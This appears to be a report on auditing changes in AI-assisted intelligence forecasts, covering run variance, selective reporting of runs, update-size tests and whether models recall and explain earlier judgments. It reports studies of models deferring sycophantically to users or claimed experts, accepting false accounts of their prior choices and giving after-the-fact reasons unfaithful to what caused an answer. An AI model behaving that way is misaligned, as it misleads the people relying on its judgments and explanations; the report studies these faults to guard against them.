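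Banks have a similar problem when a forecast of loan losses changes after they update their loan data, economic scenario and models. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe the usual practice of replacing one input at a time and recording how the forecast changes at each step. The change attributed to each input depends on the order of replacement, and averaging over every order requires forecasts for 2ᵏ combinations of *k* inputs. For an AI judgment, three inputs (evidence, model and wording) would require eight combinations, and five would require 32, or 320 runs at ten per combination.

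Some combinations may be impossible to run. The old model's context window may be too small for the new folder, or the provider may have withdrawn the old model. Mei and Lin recommend treating inputs that depend on each other as a single input. They also advise choosing any groups before looking at the results, since a different grouping can change the shares.

Some official forecasters already publish a breakdown like this. The New York Fed's *Nowcasting Report* (2019) for 5 April itemised the latest changes in an estimate of U.S. economic growth. Payrolls had grown by 196,000, compared with the model's forecast of 61,500, which raised the estimate by 0.023 percentage points. Revisions to older data added 0.064 points, and revisions to the model's own parameters added 0.004. The New York Fed calculates the effect of each release by multiplying the difference between the actual and forecast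 figures by a weight. A language model has no such fixed weight for each report, so an agency has to rerun it to get comparable figures.

### Adding the wording

Wording is a third possible cause of a changed answer. The study of policy statements separated the effect of wording from random variation by repeating each wording. An agency can also measure the effect of the model by running each wording several times on each of several models.

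Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, using 10 prompts and running each combination of model and prompt 100 times. They divided the variance in the originality and number of ideas per answer among models, prompts and repeated runs.

| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
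|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Particular pairings of prompt and model | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated runs | 11% | 34% |

The shares differ greatly between two measurements of the same answers, so an agency can't apply shares from another task to its own. The 36% figure also overstates prompt sensitivity as this report uses the term, because several prompts included instructions to take a different approach, such as adopting a creative persona.

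With only one run of each combination, random variation could not have been separated from the other effects. *Brittlebench* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its figures and treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. A model that always refuses would look perfectly stable, so *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) marks the variation as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers.

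Once an agency has measured the separate variances, it can decide how to spend its runs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a general formula. For one question and one model, it reduces to:

variance of the average = *σ*²(wording) / *V* + *σ*²(run) / (*V* × *R*)

Here *V* is the number of wordings and *R* is the number of runs per wording. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 between wordings and 0.04 between runs, and the agency is limited to 30 runs. If it uses them all on one wording, the average has a standard deviation of about 0.05. If it uses ten wordings with three runs each, the standard deviation falls to about 0.017.

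Messing therefore treats error margins based only on reruns as lower bounds. In a test of AI safety ratings, using three wordings and three rating models with a single run of each reduced the standard error by 49%, at nine times the original cost. Five wordings and eight runs of each reduced it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. Most of the gain came from adding rating models. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) also found that model choice had a large effect when several models scored the same texts. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the texts.

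To detect a revision, the agency should use the same wordings on both days, so that most of the effect of wording cancels out. If the colleague rewords the question on Tuesday, the chance threshold for two single runs rises from 11 points to almost 18.

### Choosing which run to report

These calculations assume that the agency counts every run. Suppose a model answers "likely" in 20% of runs and an analyst wants that answer. The chance of getting it at least once in *k* runs is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 67% for five runs and 89% for ten. The analyst can then discard the other runs and paste the one that answered "likely" into a draft, with its argument and references to real reports.

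Reporting only the highest of several runs also inflates numerical estimates. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.10, the highest of ten estimates will be about 0.15 above the average. Messing describes a similar practice on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models, where a developer tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 before launch and published only the top score.

An analyst might read an answer that looks wrong, assume the system made a mistake, and ask again. If she stops as soon as an answer looks right, she has selected the result that fits her expectations, even if she didn't intend to deceive anyone. This is particularly harmful when the evidence has changed, because she is most likely to discard an answer that is correct but surprising.

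Choosing among wordings and models gives even more freedom. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 text-labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. A researcher who chose a convenient model and prompt could have found a statistically significant effect in 94.4% of the cases where none existed, and could have reversed the direction of 68.3% of real effects. Baumann and colleagues concluded that such selection is almost impossible to detect afterwards.

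Repeating a reported run doesn't reveal that the analyst selected it for its result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that the chosen settings may well give similar results again, since the researcher chose them for the results they gave. Deterministic serving makes this worse, because an analyst can try ten seeds and report one that gives "likely" every time.

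Thomas and colleagues propose that researchers register their method in advance and then apply it to the next suitable model released. In two tasks with no real effect to find, this would have blocked about 73% of the false results. An agency with a deadline can't wait for a new model, but it can set the question's wording, the number of runs and the rule for combining them before it sees any answers. It could also repeat the question on a second model the analyst hasn't tried.

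Unreported reruns defeat the change standard because they hide why the judgment changed. The explanation may cite a new report and make a reasonable argument, but the judgment changed because somebody kept rerunning the model. In the Tren de Aragua case, Joe Kent had to ask analysts to rethink their assessment, and his emails left a record. An official who wanted a different answer from a model could rerun it without emailing anyone or facing a colleague's objections.

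A log of every run would show how many times the analyst asked a question, the wording and settings used each time, and which answer went into the draft. If the system answered "likely" in two of ten runs on the same folder and "unlikely" in the rest, a reviewer could see that "unlikely" was still its usual answer. If the cited run was nearly always the last one, the reviewer could suspect that the analyst had stopped after getting the answer they wanted. The log would also show when an analyst had a good reason to rerun a question, such as half the folder failing to load.

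The server should write the log automatically, because an analyst who discards a run as a mistake may not think it worth recording. Even then, the log would miss runs the analyst made on another system.

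## How models revise a forecast when new evidence arrives

Once an agency has established that a judgment moved by more than chance would explain, it still has to check whether it moved in the right direction and by the right amount. Suppose a system puts the chance of closure at 30%, and then a report arrives that the navy is loading mines. How far the estimate should rise depends on the report's likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable such a report is if closure is coming than if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, multiplies the odds by this ratio. If the ratio is 4, odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7, or about 63%, and the wording changes from "unlikely" to "likely". A new estimate of only 35% would be an underreaction, and 90% would be an overreaction.

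The likelihood ratio of a real news report isn't known, so researchers judge revisions indirectly. They compare each revision with changes in a human crowd's forecasts, with what eventually happened, or with the forecaster's own earlier estimates.

### Small models and a human crowd

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, built a test called EvolveCast from Metaculus, a website that combines people's forecasts of events. They used yes-or-no questions with at least 100 forecasts. They treated a new comment on a question as a sign that news had come out, searched the preceding week's articles, and kept the one closest in meaning to the comment. This produced 1,613 question-article pairs. For each pair, a model answered the question once as of its opening date, without the article, and once as of the article's date, with it. The researchers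 compared the change in the model's confidence with the change in the crowd's.

They concluded that models often moved in the right direction but not far enough, though their figures only weakly support the claim about direction. When they classed each change as up, down or unchanged, the change in the models' stated confidence matched the crowd's in only 22% to 35% of cases, while picking a label at random would match in 33%. The best model reached 49% when they asked it directly which way the news should move the forecast. Every model's confidence was also further from the crowd's after the news than before it.

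The answer scale explains part of the poor result. Models gave their confidence from 1 to 10, so their smallest change was about ten points, while any change in the crowd's forecast counted as a movement. If the crowd went from 60% to 62% and a model sensibly stayed at 6, this counted as a mismatch.

The evidence that the changes were too small is also indirect. The paper measures size with squared errors, which show that the models' changes differed from the crowd's but not whether they were smaller. The clearest sign of underreaction is that two of the larger models leaned towards answering "still" when asked for the direction of change. Giving those models every article since the question opened, instead of just the latest, made them agree with the crowd less often.

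All six models in the test were small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the systems an agency would use today.

### The crowd or the outcome as the yardstick

Yuan and colleagues chose to score each update against the crowd's forecast because scoring it against the yes-or-no outcome would reward a forecaster who jumped to 100% on weak evidence and got lucky. Even if the strait closes in November, 30% may have been the best estimate anyone could make in May.

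*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts by advanced agents to forecast 30 live questions. It found that some agents overstated evidence or changed probabilities without enough support, but attempts with these errors predicted the right outcome about as often as those without.

The crowd has weaknesses too. Its members had read more than one headline, so they were not revising their forecasts in response to that article alone. A crowd can also be late or wrong, and an agency will seldom have a hundred forecasters who have all read the same secret reports.

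Outcomes are more useful across thousands of updates, because luck averages out. Researchers can then check whether events happened more often after large upward revisions, and by as much as the revisions implied.

### Newer models

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) used outcomes this way to test current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models judged biological hypotheses, such as whether a drug raises a gene's activity in a type of cancer cell, as up to 16 related experimental results arrived one at a time. The researchers already knew the result of the experiment that tested each hypothesis directly. They converted each update into the likelihood ratio it implied and calculated a slope that equals 1 when updates are the right size on average and falls below 1 when they are too large.

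On average, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction, up after supporting results and down after contrary ones. But every model's slope was below 1, which means the updates were too large. The open model Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, had a slope of 0.13, so its updates were about eight times too large. A version of Qwen3 that the team had trained to give accurate probabilities had the best slope, 0.89, and the two frontier models fell in between. Another trained version made the most accurate forecasts but had a slope of only 0.41, so a system's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether it revises its forecasts by the right amount.

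These were laboratory results, and intelligence reports are messier. Each estimate also came from a single run. Random differences between runs look like updates that the outcomes do not justify, so they probably account for some of the apparent overreaction.

Models may also respond unequally to good and bad news. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) reports that models revised their judgments more in response to worsening medical evidence than to matched improving evidence. When the evidence was strong, the worsening version produced the proportionally larger revision in 67% of comparisons and the smaller one in 27%. If the same bias affects warnings, an even mix of alarming and reassuring reports would push the strait estimate upwards.

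Systems that must find their own evidence can instead fail to revise their forecasts. In *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), agents worked through a simulation of three months of real news, day by day, and could revise their forecasts on 330 questions at any time. In early trials, DeepSeek and Qwen models submitted forecasts on the first day and then only advanced the calendar, until the researchers added prompts to encourage updates. GPT-5.5 performed best. On the election of Nepal's prime minister, it cited reasonable evidence for its revisions, which moved in the same direction as a betting market but later. On a few other questions, including the Super Bowl, it revised its forecast before the market moved.

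Two larger comparisons also found that models trailed markets. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used 1,367 real events and found that models absorbed information more slowly than markets as the events neared resolution. In *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), research tools improved the forecasts of all 12 models, with larger gains when more new evidence arrived, but every model still trailed the market.

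These results may be compatible. Models seem to overreact to evidence they are given, whereas agents can be late to revise a forecast because they don't check for new evidence. This is an inference from different tasks and models, so an agency would need to test its own system for both faults.

### The martingale test

A forecaster's own record can reveal faults even without other forecasters or a known outcome to compare it with. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (Wilkinson and Ferro, 2026) summarises and extends the economist William Nordhaus's work on repeated forecasts of the same quantity. If each forecast makes full use of the earlier ones, the revisions average zero and do not correlate with each other. A sequence is called a martingale if its expected next value, given everything so far, equals its present value.

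An analyst whose estimate is 40% but who expects it to be 50% next week should raise it to 50% now. Large revisions are fine as long as their direction was unpredictable. If tomorrow's satellite pass is equally likely to raise a 40% estimate to 60% or lower it to 20%, the expected change is zero.

To run the test, a researcher collects many pairs of successive estimates and fits a line:

change in belief = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × present belief + error

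For a rational forecaster, the slope *β*₁ is zero. A positive slope means that high estimates tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, a pattern called entrenchment. A negative slope means that high estimates tend to fall and low ones to rise, as happens when a forecaster overreacts to one piece of evidence and later has to correct the estimate.

The test can mislead if it leaves out resolved questions. Suppose the chance of closure this year is 20%, including a 2% chance that it happens this month. If the month passes without a closure, the estimate should fall to about 18.4%. The 2% chance of a jump to 100% balances that fall, so the expected change is zero. But an agency that examined only questions still open would see estimates fall over time and could wrongly suspect a fault.

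Passing the test is also not enough, because a system that answered 50% to every question, whatever the evidence, would pass perfectly. Wilkinson and Ferro therefore define a stricter standard that also requires the final forecast to be calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

### Entrenchment while reasoning

*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) applied this slope to language models. It compared the view a model expressed early in its written reasoning with the view it reached later. Another model, GPT-4o, rated each view from 0 to 1. The study tested six models on forecasting questions, contested opinions from a Reddit forum, and whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. It tried three kinds of instructions for each task.

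With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, task and instructions had a positive slope. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasting and 0.103 for the contested opinions. A slope of 0.037 means if one estimate starts 50 points above another, the gap widens by about two points at each step, and the effect can build up over many steps.

Instructions to think critically made little difference, with an average slope of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no instructions. Debate looked more promising, since none of the 18 slopes differed significantly from zero when two copies of a model argued opposite sides of a forecasting question.

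In the forecasting tasks, combinations with slopes further from zero also tended to be less accurate. This is a correlation across test conditions, so it does not prove that entrenchment caused the errors.

The models received no new evidence between the two views, so the study shows what happens when a model thinks for longer, not how it responds to new evidence. The result still matters for the change standard, because a model whose forecast rises from 52% to 60% as it reasons has moved from "roughly even chance" to "likely" and will have produced several paragraphs that look like different reasoning. The models are also old now, and He and colleagues did not systematically study models trained specifically to reason.

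### Movement compared with uncertainty

The economists Augenblick and Rabin developed a related check, which compares how much an estimate moves with how much uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the estimate. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p*, uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero once the answer is known. For a rational forecaster, movement and the reduction in uncertainty are equal on average.

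Suppose an estimate stays at 40% until the year ends. If the strait has closed, the estimate jumps to 100%, a movement of 0.6², or 0.36. If not, it drops to 0%, a movement of 0.4², or 0.16. The average movement is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.24, which equals the uncertainty at the start, 0.4 × 0.6.

Suppose a system goes from 40% to 60% and back, twice. Its movement is 4 × 0.2², or 0.16, but it ends as uncertain as it began. One such episode could be bad luck, since real evidence sometimes conflicts. If movement exceeds the reduction in uncertainty across many questions, the system is overreacting to evidence, and if movement is smaller than the reduction, the system is reacting too little. An agency could calculate this from a list of dated estimates, without deciding how strong each report was.

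### How random variation imitates overreaction

Run-to-run variation corrupts both measures, because a single run gives only a noisy reading of a model's typical estimate. Suppose the underlying estimates never change. They vary across questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.06. If today's reading for a question happens to be too high, tomorrow's will probably be lower. High readings therefore tend to precede falls, and the fitted slope is:

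−0.06² / (0.2² + 0.06²) ≈ −0.08

This looks like overreaction, although the model has not reacted to anything. The errors also add 2 × 0.06², or 0.0072, to the movement at every step without reducing uncertainty. The false signals grow quickly with the spread between runs:

| Standard deviation between runs | False slope | False movement per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | −0.01 | 0.001 |
| 0.04 | −0.04 | 0.003 |
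| 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.007 |
| 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.020 |

Noise can also make an entrenched model appear rational. At a spread of 0.04, the false slope almost exactly cancels the average entrenchment of 0.037 that He and colleagues measured in forecasting. Because this kind of noise lowers the slope, it is unlikely to explain the positive slopes they found. If the rating model's errors were independent, the true entrenchment was probably somewhat larger than they reported.

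Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, proposed a correction. Claude Opus 4.8 had noticed the bias while searching for bugs, although the fix it suggested was incomplete. The team's correction uses three successive readings instead of two, which I will label *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃:

corrected slope = Cov(*b*₃ − *b*₂, *b*₁) / Cov(*b*₂, *b*₁)

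Cov is covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. The ordinary slope is biased because the error in *b*₂ affects both the measured present belief and the measured change from it. The error in *b*₁ is unrelated to the errors in the later readings, so it has no systematic effect on either covariance.

The team used reversals to estimate how much of the movement was noise. One reading that is too high by chance creates a rise and then a fall, so noise tends to make successive changes go in opposite directions. The team used the average product of successive changes to estimate how much movement to subtract. Real overreaction can also produce reversals, so this correction may remove some of the overreaction it is meant to help detect.

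To check the method, the researchers simulated 300 series of estimates from an agent that followed Bayes' rule exactly, then added noise. The correct slope and excess movement were both zero. The correction changed the measured slope from −0.035 to 0.002 and excess movement from 0.024 to −0.001.

Akke and colleagues then tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on choosing chemical and biological experiments in successive rounds. Even after the correction, the models overreacted to new results at every step. Their beliefs moved about three times as far after the first results as after later ones. This is compatible with the finding of entrenchment, because the models that became entrenched were reasoning without new data.

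The correction assumes that errors are independent from one reading to the next. This assumption fails if Tuesday's prompt contains Monday's answer and the model tends to stick to it. An agency can also reduce the noise directly by averaging several runs for each reading. With ten runs, the false slope in the example shrinks from −0.08 to about −0.01. Both measures describe averages over many questions, so they can show a system's tendencies but not whether a particular revision was justified.

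### When more coverage makes a forecast worse

A system can also go wrong because it relies on bad evidence. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) gave three forecasting systems, which used small models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, 500 questions with known outcomes and an archive of 17.4 million news articles. They then added fabricated articles and measured how the forecasts changed.

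The researchers first measured how much forecasts changed between runs when no news was added. One system's forecasts differed by 0.06 on average between two runs, and 12% of them crossed 50%. Without this baseline, the researchers could have mistaken chance flips for effects of the false news.

Adding five balanced articles per question, which favoured neither answer, still raised forecasts by 0.03 to 0.07 on average. Fabricated articles did far more damage, worsening the strongest system's Brier score from 0.18 to 0.37. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25. In one system, forecasts shifted by almost the same amount whether the articles carried the name of a major news agency or an obscure site. This is a serious fault for intelligence work, because analysts are supposed to weigh the quality of their sources.

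Genuine news also made forecasts worse. One system's score worsened from 0.159 without articles to 0.250 with them, even though the articles made it slightly better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. This happened because its average forecast rose with the number of articles, from 0.20 with none to 0.46 with three to five, while only 15% of the events happened. The system apparently treated any coverage of an event as a sign that it would occur.

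Suppose two reports say that the navy is loading mines, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reports are independent, the ratios multiply to 16 and the estimate should rise from 30% to 87%. If the second report only repeats the first, the estimate should rise only to 63%. A model that misses the repetition would write "very likely" instead of the correct "likely", and its explanation would look better supported because it cited two sources.

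Making a separate forecast from each article and taking the median improved the score on genuine news from 0.250 to 0.222. Stronger systems may not need this method, because research tools helped every model in *Forecast-Dojo*.

### Models following a war

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026), the study closest to an intelligence analyst's daily work, followed the 2026 war with Iran. At 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, the researchers gave models earlier news and asked three to five questions about what would happen next, such as whether Iran might disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. They asked 42 of these questions in all, plus five broader ones that they repeated each time. The war began after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised its course.

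Early in the war, the models predicted rapid containment, but later they described a longer war of attrition that drew in the region. They were more reliable on economics and logistics than on politics involving many actors.

Models also weighed the same evidence differently. On 27 February, the day before the strikes began, the news included both a huge American military deployment and reports of progress in talks in Geneva. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash gave the talks considerable weight. In Claude Sonnet 4.6's analysis, the deployment had created its own momentum toward military action.

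In this deliberately qualitative study, the researchers read the answers by hand to find patterns of reasoning, and they say the questions are not a conventional benchmark. Their findings show that the models' accounts changed in response to events, but do not show whether the revisions were the right size.

The changes also had more than one possible cause. The models answered each question without seeing their earlier answers, so they were not revising their earlier accounts as an analyst would. When the news exceeded 480,000 characters, the software dropped the oldest articles, so an answer could change because an old report was missing. The input may also have included some later news. One answer for 28 February discusses the appointment of Mojtaba Khamenei as Supreme Leader, which the study's timeline dates to 3 March.

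An agency could adapt the design to measure the size of revisions. It would save the exact folder for each date, keep the older reports in it, and ask the model for a probability on the same question several times per date. With enough questions, it could apply the corrected martingale test to the averages.

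## Whether a model knows its earlier judgment and the reason it left it

Even a revision of the right size needs an explanation. The quickest way to get one is to ask the system, "Last month you judged closure unlikely. Why is it now likely?" The reply is useful only if the system can correctly identify whether it gave the earlier judgment and report what produced the change. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly on questions much simpler than an intelligence estimate.

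### False accounts of an earlier choice

Choice blindness is a failure to notice that a choice attributed to you is not the one you made. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose between two pictures of faces, and researchers secretly swapped the chosen picture for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and some gave detailed reasons for choices they had never made.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried a version of this on fifteen models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot responses, picked the better one in each pair and explained why. When the model had picked B, Wu wrote "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger. The model's first answer was still in its context window.

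Nine of the models accepted the false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. In one exchange, DeepSeek-V3 had called Response A "unhelpful and repetitive", but after the false account it wrote that A was stronger and that B introduced a confusing tangent.

The nine models with low rates could read their choice and the argument for it a few lines up in the text, so the rates do not show that they remembered it. To see what the models relied on, Wu repeated the test with a first answer that contained only the label of the chosen response. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Rates rose significantly in four of the fifteen models and fell in one, while six models rejected the false account almost every time with or without the argument. The label was still in view and was enough to correct the user, so DeepSeek-R1 either failed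 to use it or went along with the user anyway.

A model cannot read back an earlier judgment if its context window holds no record of it. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, told two open models to "secretly choose" one of ten numbered options and reply only "DONE". When asked later which option they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. The text before that question was the same in every run, so no run had a choice of its own to recall. When Shkolnikov wrote a choice into the text beforehand, the models gave that option a probability of about 99.9%.

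A colleague who opens a new session on Tuesday and asks why the system answered "unlikely" on Monday is in the first situation. If she misremembers and asks why it answered "likely", the system cannot correct her and may well explain a judgment it never produced. She should paste in the published judgment, and Wu's result suggests including the argument for it as well as the term.

### The comparison with people

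Wu also tested 50 people recruited online, who compared pairs of chatbot responses in the same way. They failed to report 91% of 200 swaps. Their written justifications drew on the swapped-in response in 21% of the swapped cases, but in 34.5% they drew on the response originally chosen, even though the participant had not objected to the swap. Most of the other justifications were too vague to trace to either response.

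The models look much better than the people, but the comparison is unfair because the models had their first answer in front of them, while the people saw only the swapped response and had no record of their choice. If Wu had removed that record, a model would have had nothing left of its choice, whereas many of the people evidently kept some trace of theirs.

An analyst who has worked on a judgment for weeks probably remembers it better than someone comparing two unfamiliar texts for a small fee. In an earlier study of moral attitudes, which Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of the reversals. That is more than 9%, but people still often defended the opposite of what they had said.

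### Yielding to pressure

A model may drop its earlier judgment as soon as someone objects, even when the prompt describes that judgment correctly. In another of Wu's conditions, the user correctly described the model's choice, then said the other response was much better and the model should reconsider. The median model dropped its choice in 91.4% of cases. This figure covers thirteen models and excludes two others because a coding error had mixed a false account into their prompts.

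A model that defers to the user about which of two chatbot responses is better isn't clearly making a mistake, because the choice is partly a matter of taste. Deference is more worrying when questions have correct answers. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) gave four models exam questions in English and four Indian languages, along with a bare claim about what someone else had answered. When told that an expert had picked a particular wrong option, the models switched to it on 41.1% of the questions they had previously answered correctly, compared with 12.5% when told that most people had picked it.

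Challenging a model's answer is also a poor way to find errors. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges with no content made models abandon correct answers, but neither challenges nor repeated questions led them to fix wrong ones.

*FIGS* (2026) tested eight current models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found that they were still often sycophantic, meaning that they told users what the users seemed to want to hear. An instruction to put accuracy first lowered the rate of sycophancy in all eight. It also made most of them more prone to the opposite fault of being cold or paternalistic, which an intelligence agency could probably tolerate.

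Models also change correct answers in response to arguments, even when nobody pressures them. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models answer exam questions and then showed them an argument for a wrong option. Qwen3.5-35B abandoned 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 23.4% and Llama-3.1-8B 97.3%. Across models and conditions, the rate averaged 20.9% in elementary mathematics and 80.6% in security studies, the closest of the 57 subjects to intelligence work. A model can check a mathematical argument by calculation, whereas a plausible case for a wrong answer in security studies is easier to write and harder to refute.

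Adding "the front office thinks closure is likely" to a prompt may be enough to change a model's judgment. An agency can't find out how easily its model's judgment changes by asking the model. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' answers predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as the model's own answers about itself. The agency has to add such statements to prompts and count how often the judgment changes.

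### Showing a model its earlier answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) measured how seeing its first answer affects a model's second. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a given city. They then asked again and either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". The second prompt also included advice from another model and how often that model was supposedly right. The researchers had invented this other model, so they could choose whether its advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it or was neutral.

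The table shows how often the second answer differed from the first.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% |
| Agrees with first answer | almost 0% | 0% |
| Disagrees with first answer | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

The paper does not report the 12%, which is calculated from its averages. In the top row, the model received no new information in either column. When its first answer was hidden, random sampling and small changes in the prompt still altered about one answer in eight. Showing the first answer removed all of this variation but more than halved the model's response to disagreement.

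The effect depended on who the model was told had given the first answer. When Kumaran and colleagues said that it came from a different model, the second answer differed from the first 33.2% of the time with the first answer shown and 31.3% with it hidden, which is not a significant difference. The model also did not simply copy the answer it was shown. When the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and displayed the wrong answer as its own, it corrected that answer about three-quarters of the time.

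Seeing its own answer also raised the model's confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, with no new evidence. A rise of that size could turn "roughly even chance" into "likely". A later paper, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), found that the confidence a model states in words reflects how committed it is to an answer more than whether the answer is right. An agency should therefore be wary of a system that keeps its old judgment and reports high confidence in it.

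The same model overreacted to disagreement. Suppose it is 80% sure of its answer, and a second model that is right 70% of the time picks the other option. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should fall to 63%, so it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, the model's changes in confidence after opposing advice were on average 2.58 times as large as they should have been. In this example, its confidence would fall to 37%, and it would switch. Its changes after supporting advice were 1.1 times the correct size.

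The model even responded to an adviser who was right 50% of the time on two-option questions, which is no better than chance. When this adviser disagreed and the first answer was hidden, the model switched more than half the time unless its initial confidence was above 77%.

These results come from one small, older model answering questions about cities. GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep answers they could see, and *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, which tested 19 models, reports that models may favour their own initial choices. The advice also contained only a verdict, with no report or argument to assess, so the 2.58 does not measure how strongly a model would react to a new cable.

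The label "yours" can also push a model away from its current answer. In some runs, Nikeghbal and colleagues told the model that it had written the opposing argument in an earlier session. This raised the rate of abandoned answers in all seven models, by an average of 7.1 percentage points, and from 23.4% to 30.4% for GPT-5.1. The label was misleading because the model had written the argument only after the researchers told it to defend a wrong option, and it could not know this in a new session.

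An earlier answer can also affect judgments on other questions. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) put a "Yes" or "No" to one question in the model's own turn and measured how it changed the answer to a different question about the same subject, such as whether chess is a sport and then whether it is physically demanding. The first answer shifted the second in all 22 open models. If an analyst asks in one session whether a navy is preparing for war and then whether it will close the strait, the second answer is not independent of the first.

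### A fresh judgment or an update

An agency that returns to a question can therefore give the system the new folder without the old judgment and compare the old and new judgments afterwards, or it can put the old judgment in the prompt and ask for an update.

In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, when the model received no advice, its confidence in its first answer was almost exactly right if that answer was hidden and 21 points too high if it was shown. After opposing advice, its confidence was about 30 points too low when the answer was hidden and about 9 points too high when it was shown. The bias toward the visible answer more than cancelled the overreaction to the advice. An agency should not rely on one error to correct the other, since their sizes could easily differ with another model or another kind of evidence.

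For the change standard, the fresh judgment seems the better starting point. It shows how the system assesses the evidence before the old conclusion can influence it, and that influence is also a concern under the objectivity standard. However, a fresh judgment is subject to the full run-to-run variation, so the agency needs enough runs to average it out. An update made with the old judgment in view will look steadier, but partly because of the label.

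One good argument for showing the model its old judgment is that the judgment may rest on a source or expertise no longer in the folder, which a fresh run would lose. But the agency can fix this by adding the missing evidence to the folder and still leaving out the conclusion.

A fresh run cannot explain a change, because its input does not include the earlier judgment. An analyst or a model has to compare the old and new arguments in a second step. If a model does this, the labels matter again. "Your earlier answer" encourages the model to stick with that answer, and "the agency's published judgment" may lead it to defer, as models did to experts. Neutral labels such as "Assessment A" and "Assessment B" are safer. The agency should also swap the labels and repeat the comparison, to check that the model isn't just choosing whichever argument is called A.

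### Reasons that come after the choice

The standard requires the explanation produced in the second step to be true. A faithful explanation identifies what caused the output. If a model explains its judgment on request after giving it, the explanation cannot have caused the judgment, although it may still describe the cause correctly.

Shkolnikov's guessing game shows how such explanations can go wrong. In one version, random sampling picked an option and added it to the text. The models' later answers followed that option in about 99% of cases, and so did the reasons they gave for it. In another version, the researcher supplied both a choice and a reason, for example that the option was an even number, and the models repeated that reason. So the models could report a reason that was in the text, but they produced one to fit the choice when the text gave no reason.

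In the earlier example, "likely" had a 35.4% chance of being the next token and "unlikely" had 52.8%. If the system draws "likely" and a colleague asks why, it will probably cite the reports to justify that word. It would have justified "unlikely" if it had drawn that instead. In both cases the true explanation includes a random number that the model has no access to.

Shkolnikov tested only two models, in a guessing game that gave them no evidence to reason about. Systems used for analysis usually write out an argument before giving a judgment. That argument can affect the judgment, so it is more likely to be the actual reason for it than an explanation written afterwards.

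### Whether a stated reason makes a difference

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested reasons that cite a missing fact. Rastogi gave small open models short profiles of several people or films and had them pick the one that answered a question, then name what was missing from a rival's profile. Rastogi then added the missing fact and asked again in a new session. If the stated reason had affected the choice, the model should now be more likely to pick the rival.

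In one case, Llama-3.1-8B rejected the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence about the death to the profile, the model switched to that film. It did not switch when he added an unrelated sentence of similar length, or when he added either sentence to the profile of a film it had not mentioned.

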